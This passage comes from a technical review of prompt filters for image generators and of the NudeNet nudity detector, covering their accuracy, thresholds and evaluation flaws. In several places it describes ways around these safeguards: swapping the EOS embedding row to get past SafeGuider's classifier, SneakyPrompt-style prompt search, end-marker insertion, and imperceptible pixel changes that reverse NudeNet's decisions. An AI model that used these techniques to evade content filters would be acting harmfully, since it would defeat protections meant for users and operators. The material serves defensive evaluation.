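2. The system finds the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones in the bank.
3. It combines the cosine similarities within each group, which leaves two numbers.
4. A second trained network turns these two numbers into a safety score.

With only one neighbour, a single word can decide the result. The paper's example is a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair. Its nearest neighbour is an explicit concept because of the verb, but the prompt correctly passes when the score is based on 11 neighbours. Performance fell when the system retrieved 20 or more neighbours, because the extra ones were barely related to the prompt.

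The paper gives two conflicting versions of the loss for the first network. Equation 8 puts a minus sign in front of each similarity, which would push harmful prompts away from other harmful prompts. Algorithm 1 does the opposite, which matches the stated aim. In its usual form, the loss is the same contrastive loss that trains Latent Guard, except that training raises a prompt's similarity to the closest prompt with the same label and lowers its similarity to all prompts in the batch with the other label.

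Suppose a harmful prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest harmful neighbour and 0.3 to the only harmless prompt, with a temperature of 0.1. The algorithm gives a loss of 0.007, so training barely moves the prompt, which is already well placed. The equation would give a loss of 5.007, and training would push the prompt towards the harmless one. The printed algorithm also applies the exponential twice to the sum over prompts with the other label, which would produce impossibly large numbers and is probably a misprint.

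The direction of the threshold is also inconsistent. In the formula, a high score means a prompt is harmless and the system flags prompts below the threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts. In the experiments, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 flagged fewer. The hair example also passes because its score is below the threshold. The experiments therefore seem to use a score where higher means more harmful, and a reimplementation should flag prompts above 0.05.

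### Blurring part of the picture

For a flagged prompt, the system generates the picture without showing it to the user and then looks for the unsafe region. It divides the latent into a grid of patches, adds noise to one patch, decodes the result and computes the new picture's CLIP embedding. If the noise lowers the embedding's similarity to a reference vector for the harmful content, the patch probably contributed to that content. The reference vector is an average of the prompt's harmful neighbours, weighted towards the closest.

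Repeating this for every patch gives the system a map of how much each one matters. The system then uses Otsu's method, a standard technique for separating an object from its background, to find the cutoff that best divides the patches into two groups. It blurs the group with the higher values and leaves the rest unchanged.

When the flag is a false alarm, this procedure will usually blur part of a harmless picture, because Otsu's method divides any uneven map in two. As described, it also compares a reference vector from the new space that the trained network creates for text with a picture embedding from ordinary CLIP. The training uses no pictures, so nothing keeps the two spaces aligned.

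Zhang and colleagues measured nudity removal, the reduction in the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet finds compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion:

| Prompts | Disciplined Diffusion | Stable Diffusion safety checker |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, natural language | 99.5% | 71.2% |
| SneakyPrompt, made-up tokens | 98.4% | 71.4% |
| I2P, sexual | 96.7% | 74.7% |
| NSFW-56k | 99.7% | 72.9% |

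The measure may favour blurring, since NudeNet can miss a blurred body part that a person would still recognise. When the researchers used the Stable Diffusion safety checker instead, it still marked 14% to 20% of the results as harmful at the default threshold, though some of these may be false alarms.

It is also unclear which version of the system produced the pictures. The method section describes blurring, but the discussion of examples states that the system does not return blurred pictures. That discussion also describes a scene in which two partly nude figures became fully clothed, which blurring a finished picture could not do.

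### The prompt score on its own

At the default threshold, the prompt score flagged 98% of I2P's sexual prompts, 99% of each SneakyPrompt set and 94% of NSFW-56k. The paper doesn't report how often it flagged harmless prompts. On harmless COCO captions, the full system lowered the average match between caption and picture only from 24.56 to 24.45, so it cannot have badly damaged many pictures. This is only indirect evidence about false alarms, and plain photo captions are an easy test.

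Another experiment came closer to testing the score alone, but its result is hard to believe. The researchers blocked every flagged SneakyPrompt prompt and measured a nudity removal of 74.5%. If the system had flagged 99% of the prompts, as in the threshold test, blocking them should have removed almost all the nudity. The full system also reached only 92.8% in this experiment, against 99.5% on the same collection in the main results. The paper explains neither difference.

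The experiment suggests that comparing a prompt with both kinds of neighbour helps even without a trained embedding space. When raw CLIP embeddings replaced the first network's output, the system still removed 83.2% of the nudity, although that figure includes the effect of blurring.

### Attackers who know the filter

When Qi and colleagues attacked their own filter, their highest success rate was 1.84%, or four of about 218 prompts, judging by the percentages. They started from P4D's sexual prompts and adapted only one search method, so other methods might succeed more often.

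They also tried adding up to nine extra end markers at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt, a trick that works on some chatbots but had no effect here. They attribute the difference to chatbots processing text in order while CLIP processes all tokens in parallel. But CLIP's text encoder, like chatbots, lets each position draw only on earlier ones. A simpler explanation for markers at the end is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 already fills unused positions with end markers.

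In a third attack, the researchers replaced the EOS row of a harmful prompt with the row from a harmless one. This gets past the classifier, which uses only that row, while the U-Net still receives the other 76 rows from the harmful prompt. Qi and colleagues note that the altered table does not correspond to any text, so someone who can only type prompts cannot use this attack. A service that accepts embeddings directly would be vulnerable to it.

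Zhang and colleagues did not optimise any attack against Disciplined Diffusion. They describe SneakyPrompt as a test of resilience against adaptive attackers, but they used fixed sets of its prompts. SneakyPrompt normally queries a filter repeatedly and uses the responses to refine its prompts. Running that search against Disciplined Diffusion would have tested their main argument for blurring, that it gives attackers less to learn from than a refusal does.

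### Giving up the list

Unlike a filter with a list of concepts, SafeGuider can't be adjusted by adding or deleting an entry. To change what it blocks, the operator has to collect and label examples, then retrain the network. Training a small network on 20,000 vectors takes little compute, but finding several hundred realistic prompts about a new subject takes time, and retraining may change decisions about unrelated prompts.

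The single score also doesn't show the reason for a decision. Someone running an art service might want to allow nudity and block gore, but SafeGuider's score doesn't distinguish between them. A user who asks why the system changed a prompt can at most learn which words it removed.

Disciplined Diffusion keeps more of the list's flexibility, because an operator can add examples to the bank without retraining either network. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well this works for a subject missing from training. Latent Guard's results give some reason for caution, because at the same threshold it missed far more explicit prompts about unseen concepts than about trained ones.

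A classifier with separate outputs can give the operator back some control. *InGuard* grades each prompt from 0 to 5 for sexual content and for gore, and also checks for five cartoon characters. The operator can set different thresholds for sexual content and gore, but adding a sixth character would still require training.

### Newer text encoders

SafeGuider's classifier learned from the EOS rows of one CLIP encoder, and rows from another encoder mean something different to it. Qi and colleagues adapted it to two other generators and again measured the share of prompts it missed:

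| Generator | Text encoder | I2P, sexual | Ring-A-Bell, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.48% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 5.37% | 0.01% |
| Flux.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | 6.44% | 0.41% |

Flux.1 uses the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the original classifier works there without changes. For Flux.1's T5 encoder, the researchers reduced each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and trained a new classifier. The paper reports only one set of results for Flux.1, so it does not show how well the T5 version works by itself. Huang and colleagues' test did not include SafeGuider on Flux.1.

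Qi and colleagues also suggest running CLIP separately alongside any generator, which avoids retraining. Results for older filters make this plausible. Li and colleagues tested Latent Guard and GuardT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four other generators, up to Z-Image, and the average share of unsafe prompts caught stayed between about 40% and 43%, so newer generators did not make these filters worse at recognising the prompts. A separate CLIP encoder also cuts a prompt after 77 positions. T5 can read much longer prompts, so the generator could act on text that the filter never receives.

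*InGuard* offers the best evidence that the approach works with language models as text encoders. Its five generators use versions of Qwen and InternVL, which have no EOS row trained to summarise a caption. The classifier therefore averages the rows of all the prompt's tokens and passes the result to a small network, which the Alibaba team trained separately for each generator. They compared it with two classifiers built on separate, smaller language models:

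| Classifier | Sexual content, accuracy | Gore, accuracy | Characters, accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| InGuard, five generators | 93.0–93.8% | 95.2–95.8% | 98.2–98.8% | 3.8–6.6% |

Accuracy here means choosing the exact grade or character, which is harder than deciding between safe and unsafe. The false-alarm rate is higher than SafeGuider's, but the harmless prompts were also harder to classify because some come close to a forbidden category. InGuard does not block every prompt it flags. It alters the embeddings of moderately risky prompts and still generates a picture.

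The network adds 6 to 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for mE5, because it classifies embeddings that the generator's own encoder has already computed. A vision-language model wrote both the training and test prompts by describing real pictures. The team did not test the classifier on prompts written to evade it and lists robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work.

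## How NudeNet detects nudity

NudeNet is an object detector, a network trained to find certain kinds of things in a picture and mark where they are. It outputs a list of body parts, and the user must decide which ones make a picture unsafe. SafeGuider and Disciplined Diffusion both base their evaluations partly on how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in the generated pictures.

### Three versions with the same name

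Bedapudi's *NudeNet* has had three main versions since its first listed release, *NudeNet* 1.0.4, on April 1, 2019. That release contained two networks. A classifier gave the whole picture one probability of being "safe" and another of being "nude", and a detector located body parts and assigned each part one of six labels. By *NudeNet* 1.1.0, in December 2019, the classifier used the label "unsafe" instead of "nude".

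The second version kept both networks and added labels for faces, feet, armpits and covered body parts, as the documentation for notAI-tech's *NudeNet* 2.0.3 shows. The third version has a new detector based on YOLOv8, a general-purpose detection network from Ultralytics, and its documentation no longer describes a classifier.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
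| Releases | April to December 2019 | August 2020 to February 2021 | September 2023 to July 2024 |
| Safe/unsafe classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detector labels | 6 | 16, or 6 in a simpler "base" detector | 18 |
| Detector's training pictures | 12,000, labelled by an online community | 160,000, labelled automatically | Not documented |

The third version comes with a small model, 320n, trained on 320 by 320 pixel images. Users can download a larger one, 640m, trained at 640 by 640. Version 3.4.2, released on July 3, 2024, was still the latest in October 2026. On the page for notAI-tech's *NudeNet* 3.4.2, Bedapudi mentions being busy with other things and asks for help maintaining it. NudeNet is still widely used, and DepScope's *nudenet* page listed about 21,700 downloads a week in April 2026.

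Older versions also remain in use. The developer of *ifnude* copied and repaired the second version because the original had stopped working. In 2026, Xue and colleagues used the second version's detector, while *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, used version 3.4.2 with the 320n model. Both papers call their detector NudeNet, but the two networks receive images at very different resolutions. Xue and colleagues resized each picture so that its shorter side was 800 pixels, while the 320n model works at 320 pixels. A body part 50 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel square picture would be 39 pixels wide at the larger size and 16 at the smaller.

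Upgrading from the second version can also break a filter without warning. The label "EXPOSED_BREAST_F" became "FEMALE_BREAST_EXPOSED", and the other labels changed in the same way. A program that still searches for the old labels finds no matches and lets every picture through.

### From picture to boxes

NudeNet's third version follows the usual YOLOv8 procedure. Ultralytics' example code, which DagsHub hosts, shows the main steps:

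1. The program scales the picture to the network's input size.
2. In a single pass, the network produces many candidate boxes. Each one has a position, a size and a score for every label.
3. For each candidate, the program keeps the label with the highest score and discards the candidate if that score is too low.
4. It converts the box back to the original picture's scale.
5. It removes boxes that mark the same thing twice.

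The last step, non-max suppression, is necessary because the network usually places several boxes around one object. OpenMV's *Non-max suppression* explains the method: the program keeps the box with the highest score, removes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. It measures overlap as:

intersection over union = shared area / combined area

Suppose two boxes are each 20 pixels wide and 40 high, and one lies 5 pixels to the right of the other. They share 15 × 40 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000 pixels, so the overlap is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the program would drop the box with the lower score.

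Each remaining detection has a label, a score between 0 and 1, and a box. One example in the documentation is an exposed belly with a score of 0.799 and the box [64, 182, 49, 51]. The box starts 64 pixels from the left edge and 182 from the top, and it is 49 pixels wide and 51 high.

NudeNet scores each box separately, so unrelated objects elsewhere in the picture do not dilute the score as they dilute a CLIP embedding. It can still miss a small nude figure in a street scene, because the figure has few pixels left after the program shrinks the picture to 320 by 320.

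### What the labels leave out

Nine of the 18 labels are for exposed parts: female breasts, male breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits and belly. Seven are for the same parts when covered, excluding male breasts and male genitalia. The other two are for female and male faces.

The documentation for NudeNet's second version describes its "covered" labels as "provocative, but covered", so they may mean more than that someone is wearing clothes. The third version's documentation lists the labels without defining them, and a user cannot know whether a belly under an ordinary jumper should count as covered.

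NudeNet has no label for a sexual act, so it can respond to one only if a listed body part is visible. A request for a kissing label was still open in early 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's issue list, *notAI-tech/NudeNet issues and pull requests*. NudeNet also has no labels for blood, weapons or injuries, so Huang and colleagues used a separate classifier to count violent pictures when they tested SafeGuider.

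NudeNet's face labels distinguish female from male but not adult from child. A picture of a child can produce the same output as one of an adult, so NudeNet is unsuitable for detecting child abuse images. The Stable Diffusion safety checker at least becomes stricter when a picture seems to show a child.

A body-part detector also cannot determine consent, and the same picture may be acceptable or abusive depending on who is in it and whether they agreed. AI Forensics' *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* deals with tools that make intimate pictures of people without their consent. Some users of AI Forensics' test service asked for pictures of clothed women in sexualised poses, which a nudity detector could miss. AI Forensics compares the faces in the uploaded photograph and the result to check whether they show the same person. NudeNet receives only one picture and does not identify anyone.

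Context also causes problems when NudeNet is used to apply ordinary moderation rules. One policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a category for non-sexual nudity, such as artistic or editorial pictures without suggestive intent. NudeNet would give a bare breast the same label in a medical photograph, a painting or pornography. The category also includes pictures of naked people whose pose or hands hide everything explicit, in which NudeNet may detect only a belly and armpits, or nothing.

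### From detections to a decision

The third version's documentation contains no rule for turning detections into a verdict. A common rule, which *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses, takes the highest score among a chosen set of labels. With *L* for that set and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

flag the picture if max score over detections with a label in *L* ≥ τ

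As with a list of blocked concepts, adding a label can only cause the rule to flag more pictures.

The documentation gives this output for a sample picture:

| Detection | Score |
|---|---|
| Exposed belly | 0.851 |
| Female face | 0.803 |
| Exposed female breast | 0.796 |
| Exposed female breast | 0.771 |
| Exposed armpits | 0.701 |
| Exposed female genitalia | 0.680 |

If the user counts only breasts and genitalia, the highest relevant score is 0.796. The rule flags the picture at thresholds of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.65 but not at 0.8. Rounding the score to 0.80 before the comparison would reverse the decision at 0.8.

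Counting other labels changes the result again. This table shows how many detections count under each choice, and the picture passes wherever the number is 0:

| Labels counted | τ = 0.45 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.65 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Breasts and genitalia | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All nine exposed parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the broadest rule flags this picture only because of the belly, and even that result may not be reliable. Another example on the same page probably comes from the same picture, since it has a belly and a face in nearly the same places, but its belly score is 0.799, just below the threshold. The sample output already appeared on the page for notAI-tech's *NudeNet* 3.0.8, from October 2023, so the current release, 3.4.2, might give different scores.

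A score of 0.8 does not mean NudeNet is right 80% of the time. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that its accuracy was relatively low even on pictures chosen because they clearly showed nudity.

The software can also discard detections before the user's rule applies. The 2019 code, which Snyk reproduces, drops detections scoring below 0.6 by default. So does Loiselle's *NudeNetUpdated*, a modified copy of the second version, except in a faster mode where the limit is 0.5. Applying a threshold of 0.45 to the default output therefore gives the same result as 0.6. Setting the limit to 0 in Loiselle's code doesn't recover the lower-scoring detections, because the program treats 0 as unset and uses the default.

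Experiments differ in which NudeNet labels they count as nudity. In their test of SafeGuider, Huang and colleagues marked a picture as unsafe if any of the nine exposed parts scored above 0.5. Under this rule, a picture of a clothed person with bare feet counts as unsafe, so the shares of unsafe pictures they reported may include some harmless ones.

The choice of which labels count as nudity can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) tested several ways of removing nudity from an image generator that builds pictures in steps of increasing resolution instead of by diffusion. On I2P prompts, NudeNet made 1,042 detections in the unmodified generator's pictures, but 711 of these were armpits, bellies or feet. UCE, which edits the generator's weights, reduced the total by 38%, to 646. When armpits, bellies and feet were excluded, the count rose by 8%, from 331 to 358.

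These figures are counts of detections, as are those in *SHIFT*, so pictures that show several people or body parts carry more weight. Under the broadest rule at 0.6, the sample picture would add five to the count but only one to the number of flagged pictures.

### Blocking, masking and counting

NudeNet can block a flagged picture or cover only the body parts it detected. Its small size makes it easy to add to other software. Version 3.4.2, including the 320n model, is a 10.6-megabyte download, less than a hundredth the size of the Stable Diffusion safety checker. NudeNet's online demonstration runs in the visitor's browser, so the pictures never leave their computer.

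Three popular programs for running Stable Diffusion have NudeNet extensions, and each gives the user a different kind of control:

- *sd webui nudenet nsfw censor*, for Stable Diffusion Web UI, has a separate threshold for each label, 0.25 by default. An operator can be strict about genitalia and lenient about bellies.
- The extension for ComfyUI, which Comfy Deploy's *Nodes Browser* describes, lets the user switch each label on or off.
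- The *NudeNet* extension for SD.Next can blur, pixelate or cover the detected parts. It can also leave the picture unchanged and write the labels and scores into the file's metadata. It typically takes less than a tenth of a second.

Masking requires more accurate detection than blocking. At a threshold of 0.7, a filter that checks for breasts and genitalia would correctly block the sample picture. A program that masks them would cover the breasts but leave the genitalia visible, because their score is only 0.68. Masking can also cover too much. If the user doesn't choose any labels, Loiselle's version puts a black rectangle over everything it detects, including faces.

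Developers can use the same detections to remove nude pictures from a collection before training a generator on it. NudeNet's second version could process whole folders, and it saved time on videos by checking only frames that differed from one another. Filtering on labels such as belly and feet would also remove many holiday and sports photographs. Using fewer labels or a high threshold would leave more nudity for the generator to learn from.

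NudeNet's third major use is in research. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet's dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 used the dataset, 29 used the classifier or model, and at least eight used neither. The review was not exhaustive, so these shares may not apply to all the works.

### Abuse images in the training data

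In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the dataset contained nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The dataset has more than 700,000 images, collected from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, so the reported images make up about one in a thousand.

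The true number could be higher, because the Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it. The Centre reports over 700,000 images in total and over 120 images of victims. Taylor (2025), in *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images*, gives the dataset's size as "tens of thousands" and refers to more than 120 victims.

Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered the dataset since June 2019. After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available there, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Centre recommends that anyone who distributes or uses such datasets take steps to keep abuse material out of them, if necessary with help from authorities or organisations that can verify images.

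People who use only the trained model do not have these images. The package contains the network's weights, and its output consists of labels, scores and boxes, so installing or running it does not give anyone a copy of the training pictures. But the images may have helped to train the model they use, and the documentation answers that question only for some versions:

- **The classifier:** 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* confirms that it was trained on this dataset.
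- **The second version's detector:** Its documentation states that at least some of the training pictures for the "base" detector came from the classifier's dataset. A program labelled them, partly by using heat maps of the regions that influenced a classifier's decision.
- **The third version's detector:** Its documentation doesn't identify the training data, and a user's question about it was still open in early 2025.

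Researchers who run version 3.4.2 therefore cannot rule out that it was trained on abuse images. The Centre wants research ethics boards to ask where a project's training data came from. A team that uses NudeNet can at least name the exact version and disclose this uncertainty. A team that finds the uncertainty unacceptable needs a different detector, because deleting images from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them.

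## How reliable NudeNet is as a checker and as a measure

On pictures that are plainly nude or plainly harmless, NudeNet is almost always right when it reports nudity, but it misses a quarter to a half of the nude ones. It also raises false alarms on borderline pictures, such as those of people in swimwear. These errors affect operators who use NudeNet to block pictures, and they affect research because many papers on removing nudity from image generators rely on NudeNet's detections as their main evidence.

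### Comparison with human labels

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight image classifiers with human judgement. They used 158 unsafe keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-made pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify, and a third settled disagreements. This left 10,146 usable pictures in 11 categories, including 1,054 from the searches for sexual content.

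The labels are themselves uncertain. Agreement between the researchers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table gives F1 scores for the sexual category. GPT-4V is an OpenAI vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. The last row is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe pictures in the test.

| Classifier | Web pictures | AI-made pictures |
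|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Flagging every picture | 0.82 | 0.76 |

NudeNet had a lower F1 score than a filter that flags everything. The safety checker did slightly better than such a filter on web pictures and slightly worse on AI-made ones. Flagging everything scores well because 69% of the web pictures and 61% of the AI-made ones were unsafe, and F1 does not count safe pictures that are correctly let through. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than for predicting how one would perform on a real service.

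They also limit how many pictures NudeNet can have caught. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × unsafe pictures caught / (all unsafe pictures + all flagged pictures)

There were 352 unsafe and 158 safe web pictures. NudeNet's F1 of 0.650 on these means that it caught 169 unsafe pictures (48%) if it raised no false alarms, and 246 (70%) if it flagged every safe picture. It therefore missed between 30% and 52% of the unsafe web pictures and, by the same calculation, between 30% and 58% of the unsafe AI-made ones. The safety checker missed at most 29% of the unsafe web pictures and between 6% and 43% of the unsafe AI-made ones.

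The comparison is somewhat unfair to NudeNet, because the sexual category includes suggestive poses, sensual dancing and sex toys. A nudity detector is not designed to flag these, whereas the safety checker's concepts cover sex as well as nudity.

The test also used NudeNet's old safe/unsafe classifier, which the current version does not include, so these scores do not apply to the body-part detector. The paper may confuse the two, since it describes the classifier's training set as about 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, a figure that NudeNet's documentation gives for the second version's detector.

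### Paintings, grids and altered pixels

Part of the drop in F1 on AI-made pictures may come from the smaller share of unsafe pictures among them, which also lowers the F1 of a classifier that flags every picture. To look for other causes, Qu and colleagues took the sexual pictures that NudeNet, the safety checker and a third detector had misclassified, grouped them by CLIP embedding and examined a typical picture from each group. Of the four groups of AI-made pictures that the classifiers had missed, two showed nudity in an artistic style and two consisted of grids of small pictures.

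The researchers then tested whether style and layout cause errors. They took web photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and used Stable Diffusion to repaint them as oil paintings at six strengths. They also tiled each photograph into 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids. They removed cases where repainting had changed the content, which left 17 photographs, some sexual and some violent, and 153 variations.

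Some decline in accuracy was likely because the classifiers had judged all the original photographs correctly. But the share of correct decisions generally kept falling as the style became stronger and the grid finer, which supports the explanation, although 17 photographs are a small sample.

NudeNet's classifier was trained on real photographs, so brushwork probably removes some of the skin texture and shading it relies on. In a 4 × 4 grid, each picture takes up a sixteenth of the image and has few pixels left once the program shrinks the whole grid. An operator can avoid the grid problem by checking each picture before combining them, but artistic styles are harder to avoid because users often ask for them.

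Qu and colleagues also changed pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Random changes did not affect NudeNet's decisions. Changes calculated from the network itself reversed 89% to 100% of its correct decisions, depending on the method. For the safety checker, the range was 40% to 100%. Someone who can only type prompts cannot make such changes, but software that adjusts a picture to lower its NudeNet score might make them unintentionally.

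### What the current detector misses

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* tested the detector, whose label names match those in NudeNet's third version. The researchers counted a picture as nude if the detector found exposed breasts, genitalia, buttocks or anus, which six of NudeNet's labels cover. Each test set had equal numbers of nude and harmless pictures. The last column is derived from the other results.

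| Source of pictures | Nude pictures caught | Flagged pictures that were nude | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own dataset | 50% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| LAION | 51% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion | 57% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The Stable Diffusion pictures came from pairs of prompts with and without a word such as "naked". Some prompts that ask for nudity may produce clothed people, and the detector would be right to pass those pictures. This probably explains few of the misses, because the researchers' own classifier agreed with the labels on 99% of these pictures.

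NudeNet did slightly better on AI-made pictures here, but it did worse on them in *UnsafeBench*. The prompts in this test were short and plain, while Lexica contains many elaborate artworks. Style may therefore matter more than whether a picture is AI-made.

The researchers also selected 300 pictures with easily recognisable nudity from each source. The detector found at least one exposed body part in 68% of the pictures from NudeNet's dataset, 58% from LAION and 73% from Stable Diffusion. A filter based on these six labels would therefore have let through almost a third of the obviously nude pictures from NudeNet's dataset.

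For the same pictures from NudeNet's dataset, the paper gives a miss rate of 21.06% and a false-detection rate of 0.11%. Both rates are shares of 1,800 possible answers, six for each of the 300 pictures, so they correspond to 379 misses and two false detections. Many of those answers concern body parts that the picture does not show, so the miss rate understates how often NudeNet misses visible parts. If the average picture showed two of the six parts, NudeNet would have missed 63% of the 600 visible parts. All 300 pictures were nude, so the 0.11% does not measure false alarms on harmless pictures.

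GPT-4V did far better on pictures from NudeNet's dataset. Qu and colleagues gave it 1,800 pornographic photographs and drawings and measured an F1 of 0.991. Every picture was unsafe, so that score means it caught about 98% of them. The comparison is only approximate, because a pornographic picture may not clearly show any of the six parts. Qu and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as a correct "unsafe" verdict.

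### Calculating how much nudity a method removed

Papers on safer generators often count NudeNet's detections before and after applying a method:

nudity removed = 1 − detections after / detections before

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by having it generate pictures, scoring them and making high-scoring results more likely. They then generated pictures from the I2P prompts and counted NudeNet detections with a score of at least 0.6. The original model's pictures had 646 detections and those from one retrained version had 15, a reduction of 97.7%.

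More than half of the original detections, 342 of 646, were feet, bellies or armpits. Leaving these out changes the ranking of the best methods in the comparison, which includes the competing methods SAeUron and AdvUnlearn.

| Model | All detections | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 31 | 4 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, "Unsafe Anchor" version | 15 | 3 |
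| SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 |

AdvUnlearn moves from third place to first. The gaps between the top three are so small that different seeds might reverse them.

The paper's abstract lists the 15 detections alongside an 18.07% rate of inappropriate content, measured with Q16, but the two results come from different versions of the model. The version with 15 detections had a Q16 rate of 33.43%, and the version with the 18.07% rate had 31 detections.

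NudeNet's misses distort the percentage removed only if it misses a different share of exposed body parts in the new pictures than in the originals. It may miss a larger share in the new ones, because the nudity that remains may be smaller, more stylised or partly hidden. If NudeNet found 60% of the exposed parts in the original pictures and only 30% in the new ones, the true totals would be about 1,077 and 50. The reduction would still be 95.4%, close to the reported 97.7%, but the number of exposed parts remaining would be more than three times the 15 that NudeNet counted.

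### Different thresholds and labels

*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) proposes a safety method for generators that need only four or eight steps. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that steers unsafe regions of a picture towards harmless alternatives during generation. Both papers use NudeNet, but their settings differ from each other and from those in earlier work. A dash marks a setting missing from the paper's description of its measure.

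| Paper | Threshold | Labels counted | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 | Nine exposed parts | Share of pictures flagged |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.6 | Eight exposed parts | Number of detections |
| Choi and Yoon | 0.6 | – | Share of pictures flagged, average score |
| Kil and colleagues | 0.8 | – | Share of pictures flagged |
| *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* | – | Six exposed parts | Share of nude pictures caught |

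Some descriptions also leave the version of NudeNet unclear. Choi and Yoon refer to a "toxic class probability", and Kil and colleagues to a "classifier", although the third version has neither. They may mean the highest detection score, or they may have used an older version.

One picture can have several detections, so the number of detections doesn't show what share of pictures were flagged. Kumar and colleagues' 646 detections came from at most 646 of the 4,703 I2P pictures (14%), and possibly fewer. The result also depends on the threshold, since a picture like the sample in NudeNet's documentation can count as nude at 0.6 but not at 0.8.

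Results also depend on the prompts. Kil and colleagues used the same generator and threshold for two prompt sets, and NudeNet flagged 63% of the pictures from Ring-A-Bell and 89% of those from P4D. Some prompt sets are also small, which makes the measured rates imprecise. Choi and Yoon reduced the share of flagged Ring-A-Bell pictures to 15.2% on a four-step generator, but this is 12 pictures out of 79, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 25%.

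Comparisons within one paper are safer if the researchers ran every method with the same prompts and settings. The ranking may still depend on the settings they chose, as the detections of feet, bellies and armpits show.

### Ruined pictures and missing people

NudeNet only detects body parts, so a picture of noise gets the same result as a picture of a clothed person. A method can therefore get a good score by damaging the generator. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, training only penalised pictures that matched unsafe prompts. The average NudeNet score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 91 to 167. Their recommended method had an FID of 99 and an even lower NudeNet score of 0.002.

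Kil and colleagues found a similar problem with RECE, a method that edits the generator's weights. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of RECE's pictures and 11.4% of those from Kil and colleagues' own method. A vision-language model found no person in 46% of RECE's pictures, compared with 1% for the other method. Some of the pictures with no person may be good landscapes, so the 46% does not measure damage alone.

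Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. An operator who wants only to prevent nudity could accept a ruined picture, just as they could accept the black image a filter returns. But papers usually claim to remove nudity while keeping the rest of the picture, and NudeNet's score cannot show that the rest was kept. Measuring the quality of images generated from ordinary photo captions does not show this either, because a method may damage only the pictures from unsafe prompts.

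### Using NudeNet to steer the generator

Some methods use a nudity detector during generation. They estimate what the finished picture will look like, compute its nudity score and adjust the process to lower that score. If NudeNet both provides the score and evaluates the result, the method optimises the measure it is judged by. It might remove the nudity or only change details that NudeNet depends on. The second possibility is realistic because tiny pixel changes reversed nearly all of the old classifier's correct decisions.

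Choi and Yoon avoided this conflict by steering with a different detector, from LAION, and keeping NudeNet for evaluation. They say an earlier method, STG, steers with NudeNet. This did not improve STG's score in their tests on an eight-step Flux generator, where NudeNet flagged 65.8% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures made with STG and 64.6% of those made without any protection. STG makes no change if NudeNet finds no nudity in the picture estimated during generation, so a miss leaves the prompt's effect intact.

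Choi and Yoon also tried steering their own method with NudeNet and had two vision-language models, LLaVA and GPT-4o, judge the results. Safety was similar with either detector. In this case, steering with NudeNet seems to have removed nudity rather than just kept NudeNet from detecting it. Showing this for any other method still requires a separate judge.

### The same pictures under two judges

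Kil and colleagues evaluated one set of pictures with both NudeNet and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The model had to choose one of four labels:

- **Not relevant:** the picture contains no person.
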